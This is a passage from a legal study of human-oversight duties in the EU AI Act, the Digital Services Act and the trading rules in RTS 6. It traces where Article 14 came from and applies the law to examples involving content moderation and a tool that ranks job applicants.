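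The final text allows slightly more outside scrutiny than the European Commission's proposal did. Under Article 40(3), very large platforms must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms if the Commission or the responsible national authority asks. The proposed article on data access did not include this duty, although Article 57 of the proposal would have let the Commission order a very large platform to explain its databases and algorithms. The final text is weaker in another respect, because it does not bind platforms to the decisions of the dispute settlement bodies. The proposal would have done so, which means people outside the company could have forced it to restore a post.

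At this stage, the DSA most clearly affected the AI Act's scope. The Commission's list of high-risk uses did not include content moderation, which Bogucki, Engler and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis*, attribute to the Commission's parallel work on platform law.

### A removal confirmed in seconds

Suppose a filter deletes a photograph of a protest because the photograph shows a banned symbol. The platform sends the photographer a statement of reasons that mentions the filter. The photographer complains that it is a news picture, and a moderator confirms the deletion four seconds after opening the complaint. At first sight, the decision is not solely automated, because a person took part.

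The platform's compliance with Article 20 depends on what the moderator did in those four seconds. The article sets no minimum time, but it requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and to reverse a decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, which they can't do unless someone or something has considered those grounds. Four seconds may be enough to judge an advertisement for counterfeit watches, but probably not a news photograph whose legality depends on its context.

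The GDPR's rule on automated decisions has similar wording, and the Spanish data protection authority does not count a person who merely passes the result along as human involvement. If the courts read the DSA in the same way, a moderator who automatically agrees with the filter would not satisfy Article 20(6). Recital 58, which refers to "human review where automated means are used", supports that reading. But an outsider would struggle to prove the breach. Platforms must publish the median time they take to decide complaints, and if that includes time in a queue, a complaint that waited two days and was then reviewed for four seconds would be recorded as taking two days.

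Even a careful moderator would review only one decision, after it was made. Article 20 does not require the moderator to tell the engineers about a mistake, or the platform to correct the filter, which may meanwhile have deleted other pictures of the same protest.

The classification changes if the filter only flags the photograph and the moderator has to approve the deletion. The moderator then works as a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, and supervises the system in use, even if the approval takes the same four seconds and is just as careless. The category depends on when a person can act and what they can change, so it doesn't measure how well they do the job. A moderator who could suspend the filter's rule on the banned symbol after several wrong deletions would have a power much closer to that of a risk manager at a trading firm.

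## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act contains a general duty of human oversight, which the DSA lacks. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them while they are running (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026). Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people (European Commission, *Article 26*).

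### What the provider must design

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It doesn't specify who is responsible, but Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to ensure that the system complies.

A stop button that staff can't find in time would not meet the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But this duty concerns the system's design, so a system can comply even if a particular customer supervises it badly.

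Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Even if a hiring tool's instructions say that a recruiter decides, the provider should expect some customers to let the tool reject applicants automatically.

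The paragraph mentions in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop, and the faults that reach the overseer may be the ones developers found hardest to remove.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, software that looks for tumours might refuse to assess a blurred scan, and its instructions might tell the hospital to have a radiologist read every scan. In both cases, the provider must choose the measure before it sells the system.

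Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available;
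- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14(4) requires that people have these abilities, but not that they use them. A tool complies with point (d) if a recruiter could override a score, even if no recruiter ever does. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also let the provider argue that its system needs less. A program that produces one report a week has little need for an instant stop.

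The power to reverse an output in Article 14(4)(d) is the closest counterpart to the kill functionality in RTS 6, but it applies in a "particular situation" and does not mention withdrawing outputs in bulk. The stop procedure in point (e) brings the system to a halt in a "safe state" but does not undo earlier outputs. The Act does not define a safe state. For a robot arm it may be standing still, but when software that ranks people stops, the rankings it has already produced may remain in use.

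Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, in Article 14. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of such software, so the exception could greatly weaken the rule if many governments use it.

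### What the deployer must organise

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the system's instructions for use. Article 13 requires the provider to describe its oversight measures in those instructions. Much of a deployer's oversight duty therefore depends on what the provider wrote.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 does not define any of these. Authority matters because staff can use the provider's override button only if the deployer allows it. Support could include time, technical help or more colleagues. RTS 6, by comparison, expressly requires a sufficient number of staff and separates the trading desk from those who control it. Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources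 when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the overseer may report to the manager who wants quick results.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This is the only general duty in Article 26 to stop using a system. It falls on the organisation, so the overseer may first have to persuade a manager that there is a problem.

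Deployers must immediately report a serious incident, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act includes incidents that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could cause a serious incident even if nobody is injured.

Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules.

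### Describing oversight in an impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what it will do if the risks occur, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

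The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but needs no approval before it starts using the system. It must also update the information when circumstances change. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on a questionnaire that deployers will have to use for the assessment. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also seeking deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems.

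### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a logistics company receives 900 applications for 30 warehouse jobs and buys a tool that scores each applicant. Recruiters interview the 90 with the highest scores. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as a high-risk use.

The rules still apply to the seller when recruiters make the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as the law firms Addleshaw Goddard and Arthur Cox summarise them, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Splitting the product into one module that analyses CVs and another that filters them would probably not help either. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft treats analysis and filtering together as high-risk where the analysis may restrict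 access to jobs.

The seller has to make all five abilities possible, and the employer has to appoint people who can use them. Article 14 doesn't prescribe particular features, so the table gives examples of how the seller and the employer might comply.

| Ability | Seller's part | Employer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | State which jobs and languages the seller tested, and show how scores are changing | Give a trained recruiter time to check them |
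| Remain aware of automation bias | Display a warning beside the scores | Cover the problem in training |
| Interpret the output | Show the main factors behind each score | Choose someone who knows what the job involves |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Let the recruiter change a rank or restore a rejected applicant | Let the recruiter do so without a manager's consent |
| Intervene or stop | Provide a control that halts ranking and any automatic messages | Have a way of handling applications by hand |

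If the seller built the tool on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply. Without such help, the seller might not know the model's limitations well enough to explain them to the employer. An employer that puts its own name on the tool, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes over the design duties. The original provider must then normally cooperate, for instance by disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails.

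As deployer, the employer must follow the instructions, appoint the overseers, monitor the tool and keep the logs. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it uses the tool on existing staff, for example to rank candidates for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. A private logistics company would not normally have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, but a city council using the same tool would.

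Suppose the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which puts parents who took time off at a disadvantage. The recruiters can override any score, but they have little reason to open the 810 applications below the cut-off, where most of those applicants are. Reading them at two minutes each would take 27 hours, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly requires anyone to read them.

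If the seller's instructions require a check of 50 randomly chosen low-ranked applications, the employer has to carry it out. If the tool had wrongly marked down one in ten low-ranked applicants, the sample would contain about five of them. If the instructions only tell recruiters to review the shortlist, an employer that follows them has a good case that it complied. An applicant's lawyer could argue that the seller had then failed to make effective oversight possible, because recruiters cannot find wrongful rejections by reviewing only the shortlist. Article 14(4)(a) supports this because it mentions detecting anomalies, but no court has yet ruled on the argument.

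Neither company has a clear duty to measure how well the recruiters oversee the tool in use. The seller can test its interface with volunteers, but it doesn't see how recruiters work at the logistics company. The employer must monitor the operation of the AI system, but a recruiter can accept every score for a year without the system malfunctioning. A court might read the duty to provide "necessary support" as including enough time for each application, but Article 26 doesn't specify how much time or how many overseers are needed.

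The Act is also unclear about past decisions. An employer that discovers the fault in March must suspend the tool if it considers that there is a risk, and must inform the seller and the authority, but it has no express duty to reconsider the people it rejected in January. Article 86 lets applicants ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them but, unlike the DSA's rules on complaints, doesn't entitle them to a second decision. Data protection and discrimination law may help them, and Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

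Enforcement may also be split, with two authorities examining different parts of the same oversight arrangement. When the AI Office supervises the seller because the tool runs on the seller's own general-purpose model, an employer unrelated to the seller still answers to its national authority.

### The position after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, and it changed Article 27 only to let deployers refer to or reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

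Article 4, on AI literacy, changed more. It previously required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals, the duty was changed because it did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

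Article 4 covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Its weaker wording does not lower the standard in Article 26, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training. Articles 14, 26 and 27 will apply to recruitment and the other Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. There is therefore no record yet of how authorities enforce them. The European Union said it delayed these articles because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time.

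Many systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be exempt when an employer buys it in 2029, if its design is unchanged. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so the employer would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

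For products, the amendments may also reduce the reach of Article 14 without altering its text. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where product legislation already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly. The Commission must add requirements corresponding to Article 14 to the separate machinery regulation by August 2028. It does not have to do the same for Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may not have the same duty to appoint a competent overseer.

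### Guidelines and the draft standard

The amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, in addition to those it already had to write on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. They set no specific deadline for these, although a recital calls for supporting measures "in due time". On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk. The general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that guidance on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers is still to come. It also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

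According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a harmonised standard would help providers demonstrate compliance by turning legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may still comply in other ways.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the AI Act's standards, have adopted an exceptional fast track. If the response to a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use the fast track for the oversight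 standard, the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

The draft is more specific than Article 14 in several places. It has clauses on the time a person has to react, on overload, and on situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also covers testing for automation bias, while the Act mentions only awareness of it. For remote biometric identification, it includes measures to keep reviewers independent of each other.

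It also divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Including retrospective review is a broad reading of Article 14(1), which requires oversight while the system is in use. The reading is defensible because a hiring tool remains in use between batches of applicants, and reviewing one batch can improve the next. Retrospective review would be less help to a person whom the tool had already ranked too low.

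The draft standard sets conditions for measures that providers leave to deployers and limits the risk that may remain. This could discourage a provider from relying on an instruction that busy recruiters are unlikely to follow. But DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An employer that buys a hiring tool will still have to work out itself how many recruiters it needs and how much time to give them.

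## Where Article 14 came from

The European Commission wrote that the five requirements for AI systems in section 5.2.2 of the impact assessment, including human oversight, derive from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The Commission's own expert group produced the guidelines, and more than 350 organisations had tried out their checklist. The Commission's account gives no role to trading or platform law.

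That explains why the AI Act has an article on human oversight, but not where each clause came from. It also covers only the requirements for systems, not the duties of organisations that use them. The drafters could have taken the topic from the expert group and some of the detail from RTS 6, so finding the source of each clause requires tracing the wording from one document to the next.

### The expert group's guidelines

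The guidelines of April 2019 describe three models of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle. At a company that uses software to rank job applicants, for example, a recruiter might check each score. The group thought that intervening in every cycle was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation, so the recruiter might look for odd patterns in the scores. With a "human in command", people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The head of recruitment might decide not to use the software for senior posts.

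The group said that being in command can include deciding not to use a system "in a particular situation" and being able to override its decisions. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires that overseers have the same two abilities "in any particular situation". The close match is good evidence of copying, because the wording is fairly unusual, the guidelines came first, and the Commission acknowledged using them.

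The stop button has a similar history. The checklist at the end of the guidelines includes the question "Did you ensure a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation". The group asked this about self-learning and autonomous systems in particular, and also asked whether the procedure would abort the process entirely, abort it in part, or hand control to a person. Article 14(4)(e) refers to "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The revised checklist of July 2020 kept the question and added one about whether the people overseeing the system had received specific training to do so.

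Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the group saw oversight as one of several safeguards, so intensive testing could make up for weak oversight. Article 14(2) reverses this by making oversight the backstop for the other requirements. The drafters therefore adapted the group's ideas as well as its wording.

### The White Paper and the Parliament's draft

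In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission listed four forms that oversight could take, with an example of each:

- A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect, as when only a person may reject an application for social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time or deactivate it, for instance with a stop button or procedure in a driverless car.
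- The designers build in limits, so that a driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

Of these forms of oversight, Article 14 makes monitoring and deactivation the general rule and keeps validation beforehand only for remote biometric identification. Built-in limits moved to a recital on constraints that the system cannot override. Article 14 has no separate clause on review afterwards, but people can obtain it in some cases under data protection law, and the DSA provides it for content moderation.

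The Commission used a driverless car to illustrate a stop function, though it could have used a trading algorithm, since firms had been working under RTS 6 for two years. The expert group's guidelines are ten months older than the White Paper, so the White Paper adopted ideas from the group, although Griesel and Matschak write at one point that the group later adopted ideas from the White Paper.

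The White Paper also explains why the AI Act has duties for users. The Commission argued that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. Developers may have little control over a system once a customer is using it, so the customer should take on the duties for that phase. This reasoning is enough to explain Article 26 without any reference to financial law.

The public consultation on the White Paper gave the Commission little reason to drop human oversight. According to the impact assessment, 63% of respondents rated it "very important" and another 22% rated it "important".

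The Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020 required "full human oversight at any time" for high-risk technologies. People had to be able to regain control when needed, including by "altering or halting" the technology. The European Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum to its own proposal that it had taken the resolution containing this draft into account. By then the Commission's staff had received the idea of a stop function from the expert group, the White Paper and the Parliament, all within two years.

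### Data protection and product safety law

Article 22 of the GDPR is older than all of these documents except product safety law. Where it permits a fully automated decision, the organisation must normally let the person concerned obtain human intervention and contest the result. Griesel and Matschak note that the expert group took up the article's principle that nobody should be subject to decisions made by machines alone. But the article covers individual decisions, not monitoring or stopping a system.

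In joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, issued in 2017 and revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. Whoever carries it out must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Both texts describe a person who stands between an automated system and its effects, and both require competence and authority, to which the AI Act adds training.

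The AI Act took its structure from product safety law. In the impact assessment, the Commission's staff described the future Act as a law of the "New Legislative Framework" type. Under this framework, which the EU adopted in 2008, the law sets general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. This approach explains why Article 14 addresses the design of a system before anyone sells it, whereas RTS 6 addresses the organisation of a trading firm.

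The wording of Article 14 also draws on machinery law. Article 14(2) covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The 2006 machinery directive defines this term as use that departs from the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), a post on a French law blog, reproduces a draft of the AI Act that leaked before the official proposal. That draft defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The Commission's staff changed only two words of the clause. No passage of RTS 6 matches Article 14 this closely.

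Under the machinery directive, a manufacturer must also first design out dangers as far as possible, then add protection against those that remain, and finally tell users about the residual risks and any training they need. Article 14(3) likewise distinguishes built-in measures from those left to the deployer, but it lets the provider choose between them.

### Who wrote the clause on overseers

Recital 49 of the leaked draft already called for measures to guarantee that the people who oversee AI have "the competence, the training and the authority necessary to carry out their role". The proposal of April 2021 had nearly the same words in recital 48. But recitals do not impose duties, and the proposal's Article 29, which became Article 26, only required users to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Users could organise their own staff as they liked.

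The Council then moved the phrase from the recital into the law. National governments discussed the proposal in a working party led by the country holding the Council's rotating presidency. Griesel and Matschak list four presidency redrafts that touched on oversight, two French (January and April 2022) and two Czech (July and September 2022). The January redraft (Council of the European Union, 2022) linked compliance with all the requirements to "the generally acknowledged state of the art", including harmonised standards, as product law normally does. The Council's final position of December 2022 required users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

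In June 2023 the Parliament went further, asking that deployers ensure overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. In Article 14 it also asked for sufficient AI literacy and "the necessary support and authority". The final text combines the Council's sentence, which made the Commission's phrase binding, with the Parliament's word "support".

Other clauses of Article 14 changed in the same way, as the table shows.

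| Clause | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities of overseers | Competence, training and authority, in a recital only | The same, as a duty of users | Competence, qualifications, training and resources; also literacy, support and authority | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Understanding the system | "Fully" understand | Understand | "Sufficiently" understand | "Properly" understand |
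| Stopping the system | "Stop" button or similar procedure | The same | The system must halt in a safe state, unless intervention would increase the risks or harm performance | The system must halt in a safe state |
| Confirming a biometric match | Two people | Two people separately, with an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work | Two people with competence, training and authority | Both sets of changes |
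| How much oversight | As appropriate to the circumstances | As appropriate and proportionate | Must reflect risk, degree of automation and context | Both ideas |

Only one change, the binding clause on staff, brought the text closer to RTS 6. The Council could have taken that wording from the Commission's recital, which it had had since April 2021. The Parliament added the requirement of a "safe state", a term engineers who design safety systems use for the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. The closest rule in the machinery directive requires that an operator be able to bring a machine "safely to a complete stop".

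### The argument that trading rules were the model

To show that Article 14's drafters borrowed directly from RTS 6, one has to establish that they knew the trading rules, that the duties in the two texts are similar, and that no closer source explains the similarity.

The Commission's staff knew about the trading rules, since they cited both MiFID II and RTS 6 in the impact assessment. But they cited MiFID II while describing an option they later rejected, which was a separate law for each risky use of AI. Neither citation shows that they had studied the articles on staff and monitoring.

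The duties also resemble each other, at least in outline. Trading firms under RTS 6 and deployers under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act both need trained people with authority who monitor a system and can stop it.

A nearer source may explain the resemblance for some clauses but not others. The table compares the two laws and gives the earliest other source for each subject, including some older than RTS 6.

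| Subject | RTS 6 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Earliest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once; be able to switch the algorithm off | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state; reverse an output in a particular situation | Machinery law, 1989 (emergency stop); expert group, 2019 (stop button and override) |
| Staff skills | Enough staff, with defined skills and training; risk and compliance staff can challenge traders | Competence, training, authority and support | Workplace equipment law, 1989 (training); data protection guidelines, 2017 (authority and competence) |
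| Monitoring | Real-time monitoring by the trader and an independent risk function; alerts within five seconds | Overseers can detect and address anomalies; deployers monitor according to the instructions | Expert group, 2019 (human on the loop) |
| Records | Record each software change, its author and its approver | Deployers keep automatic logs for at least six months | Machinery law, 1989 (technical file); police data protection directive, April 2016 (logs) |
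| Bought-in systems | The buyer is fully responsible for compliance | The provider answers for design, the deployer for use | Machinery law, 1989 (manufacturer's responsibility) |

Article 14's provision on stopping a system resembles the kill functionality only in the word "stop". It does not require a means of recalling outputs in bulk, which is the most unusual feature of the kill functionality, and its wording follows the expert group's question.

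The guidelines also say that a person should monitor a system and notice when it goes wrong, but this idea is too general to trace to any one source. RTS 6 adds a deadline for alerts and a second monitoring team independent of the trader, neither of which appears in Articles 14 and 26. The closest thing to an alert is in a recital of the final Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". That wording could equally describe a trading desk's alarm or a warning light on a dashboard.

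The record-keeping rules are even weaker evidence that trading rules shaped the AI Act. A trading firm's records cover changes to its software, whereas the AI Act's logs record what a system did. Those logs are closer to the ones police forces must keep under data protection law. Technical documentation on how the provider built the system belongs to product law.

When a company buys a system from a supplier, RTS 6 and the AI Act assign responsibility in opposite ways. Anyone who had used Article 4 of RTS 6 as a model would have put much more of the burden on the deployer.

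The clause on staff is the best candidate for borrowing from RTS 6, which also requires staff to have authority. That is not an obvious requirement for someone who monitors a machine, and training is enough under most workplace safety rules. The data protection guidelines are still the closer source, because they cover people who review automated decisions in any sector and because the Commission had said in the White Paper that oversight should not affect people's rights under the GDPR. However, no published document shows that the drafters copied from those guidelines. The match with them rests on wording and subject, like the match with RTS 6, so it weakens the case for RTS 6 without proving that the guidelines were the source.

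Article 26 also omits RTS 6's rules on staff numbers and independent control, which is some evidence that the legislators did not borrow from RTS 6. *AIA in-depth #3b*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders had sat on the expert group, proposed changes to the draft, including measures to ensure the independence and protection of people who exercise oversight. RTS 6 offered a tested model for the independence part, but the legislators did not use it. They may have thought such rules too burdensome for a small employer with one recruiter. If they borrowed only the general elements of RTS 6, the text would not show it, because those elements were all available elsewhere.

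So the case fails on the third point, because every resemblance has another source, usually one that the Commission acknowledged or that is closer in subject. Trading rules may have made the drafters more confident that such duties were workable, but Article 14 would probably look much the same without those rules.

### Did the DSA serve as a model?

The case that the DSA shaped Article 14 is weaker because of its dates. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, after the expert group had published both checklists and the White Paper had set out the four forms of oversight. The proposed articles offered no model for a stop button or for competent staff. The DSA's rule on complaints resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, so data protection law is a likely common source for any ideas the DSA and the AI Act share.

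Borrowing is more plausible for the amendments. The Parliament's phrase "properly qualified" resembles the DSA's "appropriately qualified staff", and many of the same staff at the EU institutions worked on both laws. But "qualified" is an ordinary word in a rule about staff, and the final Article 26 does not use it.

### What the drafting documents mention

The documents officials wrote to justify their choices mention both trading and platform law, but not as models for Article 14. If officials had used either law as a model, these documents are where a reference to it would most likely appear.

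The impact assessment's chapter on policy options refers to the DSA more often than to trading law. The staff expected the DSA to deal with platforms' use of algorithms, so they decided not to ban some manipulative practices or add certain transparency duties in the AI Act. One footnote summarises the DSA proposal, including its annual risk assessments, audits and access to data, but leaves out the rule on complaints. The footnote was a natural place to mention that rule if the staff saw it as a precedent for human oversight.

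Elsewhere, the mentions are about the boundaries between laws. Recital 12 of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, leaves the rules on the liability of online intermediaries untouched, "as amended by the Digital Services Act". The proposal's article on users refers to the EU's banking directive, which governs banks' internal controls, but not to MiFID II. In the leaked draft, the recitals on oversight and users' duties mention neither trading law nor the DSA. The draft credits the expert group, although the words "Building upon the key requirements developed by the High-Level Expert Group" are in square brackets, which usually mark text still under discussion.

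The Commission's internal reviewers gave the staff a reason to name any existing laws they had used as models. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal, rejected the first version after a meeting on 16 December 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) asked for a firmer justification of the prohibited practices and the list of high-risk systems, and added that "the same applies to the list of obligations". The Board also wanted lessons from the United States, China and South Korea. It approved a revised version the following spring. Neither opinion mentions trading law or the DSA. In the published assessment, the staff justified the requirements with the guidelines, the consultation and international principles, and did not cite a working EU regime for supervising algorithms, although it would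 have been useful support.

The Commission also paid for outside research by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* reviewed approaches in Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also analysed 408 position papers from the consultation and estimated what each of the five requirements would cost. The study has a chapter on the cost of human oversight but none on MiFID II or the DSA. It mentions content filtering by social media companies as a threat to freedom of expression. Because the study mostly compared other countries' general frameworks for AI, an EU rule for one industry was easy to miss.

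COHUBICOL's *AIA and TAILORed AI systems* (2021), a set of slides from a legal research project, also matches the expert group's requirement of "human agency and oversight" with Article 14. This is an outside interpretation, but it dates from five months after the proposal and agrees with the Commission's own account.

### Borrowing without citing

Supporters of the trading theory can reply that officials seldom record where a phrase came from. An impact assessment is meant to justify a policy to the Commission's leadership and the other institutions, so its footnotes tend to cite sources that will persuade those readers. An official who remembered RTS 6 while writing a recital on authority would have had no reason to add a footnote.

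The reply is partly convincing, but the staff did name comparable rules where they had them. They mentioned Canada's directive on automated decisions when discussing quality assurance, and wrote that their approach to systems that keep learning was "fundamentally in line" with an idea from the US Food and Drug Administration. National officials did the same in the Council. Denmark pointed to NIS2, the EU's planned cybersecurity directive, for wording on national security (Council of the European Union, *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). Portugal suggested taking the definition of AI from the expert group (Council of the European Union, *PT comments on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). People in the process were willing to name their sources, so the lack of any reference to RTS 6 in connection with oversight is evidence against direct borrowing, but only weak evidence,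 because these examples are few and none concerns Article 14.

RTS 6 may also have influenced Article 14 indirectly, through the expert group's guidelines. A member of the group may have had trading in mind when the group wrote its question about a stop button. The Commission's account would still be accurate in that case. The published guidelines don't show whether this happened. Robots and driverless cars are at least as likely an inspiration, since the group asked the question about autonomous systems.

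The most useful evidence on whether RTS 6 influenced Article 14 would be the Commission's 2020 working drafts of the oversight article, with comments in the margins. If an early draft required a "sufficient number" of overseers, or their independence from the business unit, and a later draft dropped that requirement, a link to RTS 6 would be much more likely. If the earliest draft already repeated the expert group's phrases, the group's work would explain most of the article's wording.

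The Commission's finance department may hold other evidence. Before the Commission adopts a proposal, its departments comment on the draft in an interservice consultation, which the Scrutiny Board's second opinion mentions. The finance department, which is responsible for MiFID II, would normally have had a chance to suggest wording from the trading rules. Its comments would show whether it did so or only asked the drafters to keep trading out of the law. Minutes of the expert group might also explain the stop button, and the Council's working party notes from 2022 might explain why governments made the clause on overseers binding.

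Interviews with the drafters would also help, although years later they may mistake a similarity between the rules for a reason behind the wording. Researchers can request the documents under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access. The institutions may refuse to release internal opinions if disclosure would seriously undermine their decision-making and there is no overriding public interest, but refusal is harder to justify now that the law is in force. Even a note citing RTS 6 beside the recital on overseers would be evidence of borrowing only in that passage, since the expert group's wording would still explain the stop button and the power to override.

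## Where the AI Act leaves trading and platforms to other laws

The Commission's staff relied on trading and platform law when they decided what the AI Act should leave out, and they recorded their reasons in the impact assessment. They did not name either as a model for human oversight, so the evidence of influence is stronger for the Act's exclusions than for the wording of Article 14.

### Why trading is not on the high-risk list

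A committee of the European Parliament (2020) included "Trading, brokering, taxation, etc." in its list of high-risk uses of AI, alongside recruitment, granting loans and automated driving. To count as high-risk, a technology had to fall under both a listed sector and a listed use, and finance was a listed sector. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, single reading*, 2020). The committee also asked in its report that the new law "should not undermine sector-specific legislation but should only cover identified loopholes". On that principle the Commission could leave trading out if it found no loophole in the trading rules.

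The European Commission's staff chose high-risk uses by ten criteria, such as how severe the harm could be, whether people could opt out and whether the outcome was reversible. The tenth was how far existing EU law could already prevent or substantially reduce the risks. The staff wrote in footnote 237 that they left algorithmic trading off their list "because this is regulated extensively" by RTS 6. They also left out brokering and emission controls but, unlike with trading, said they might include these later.

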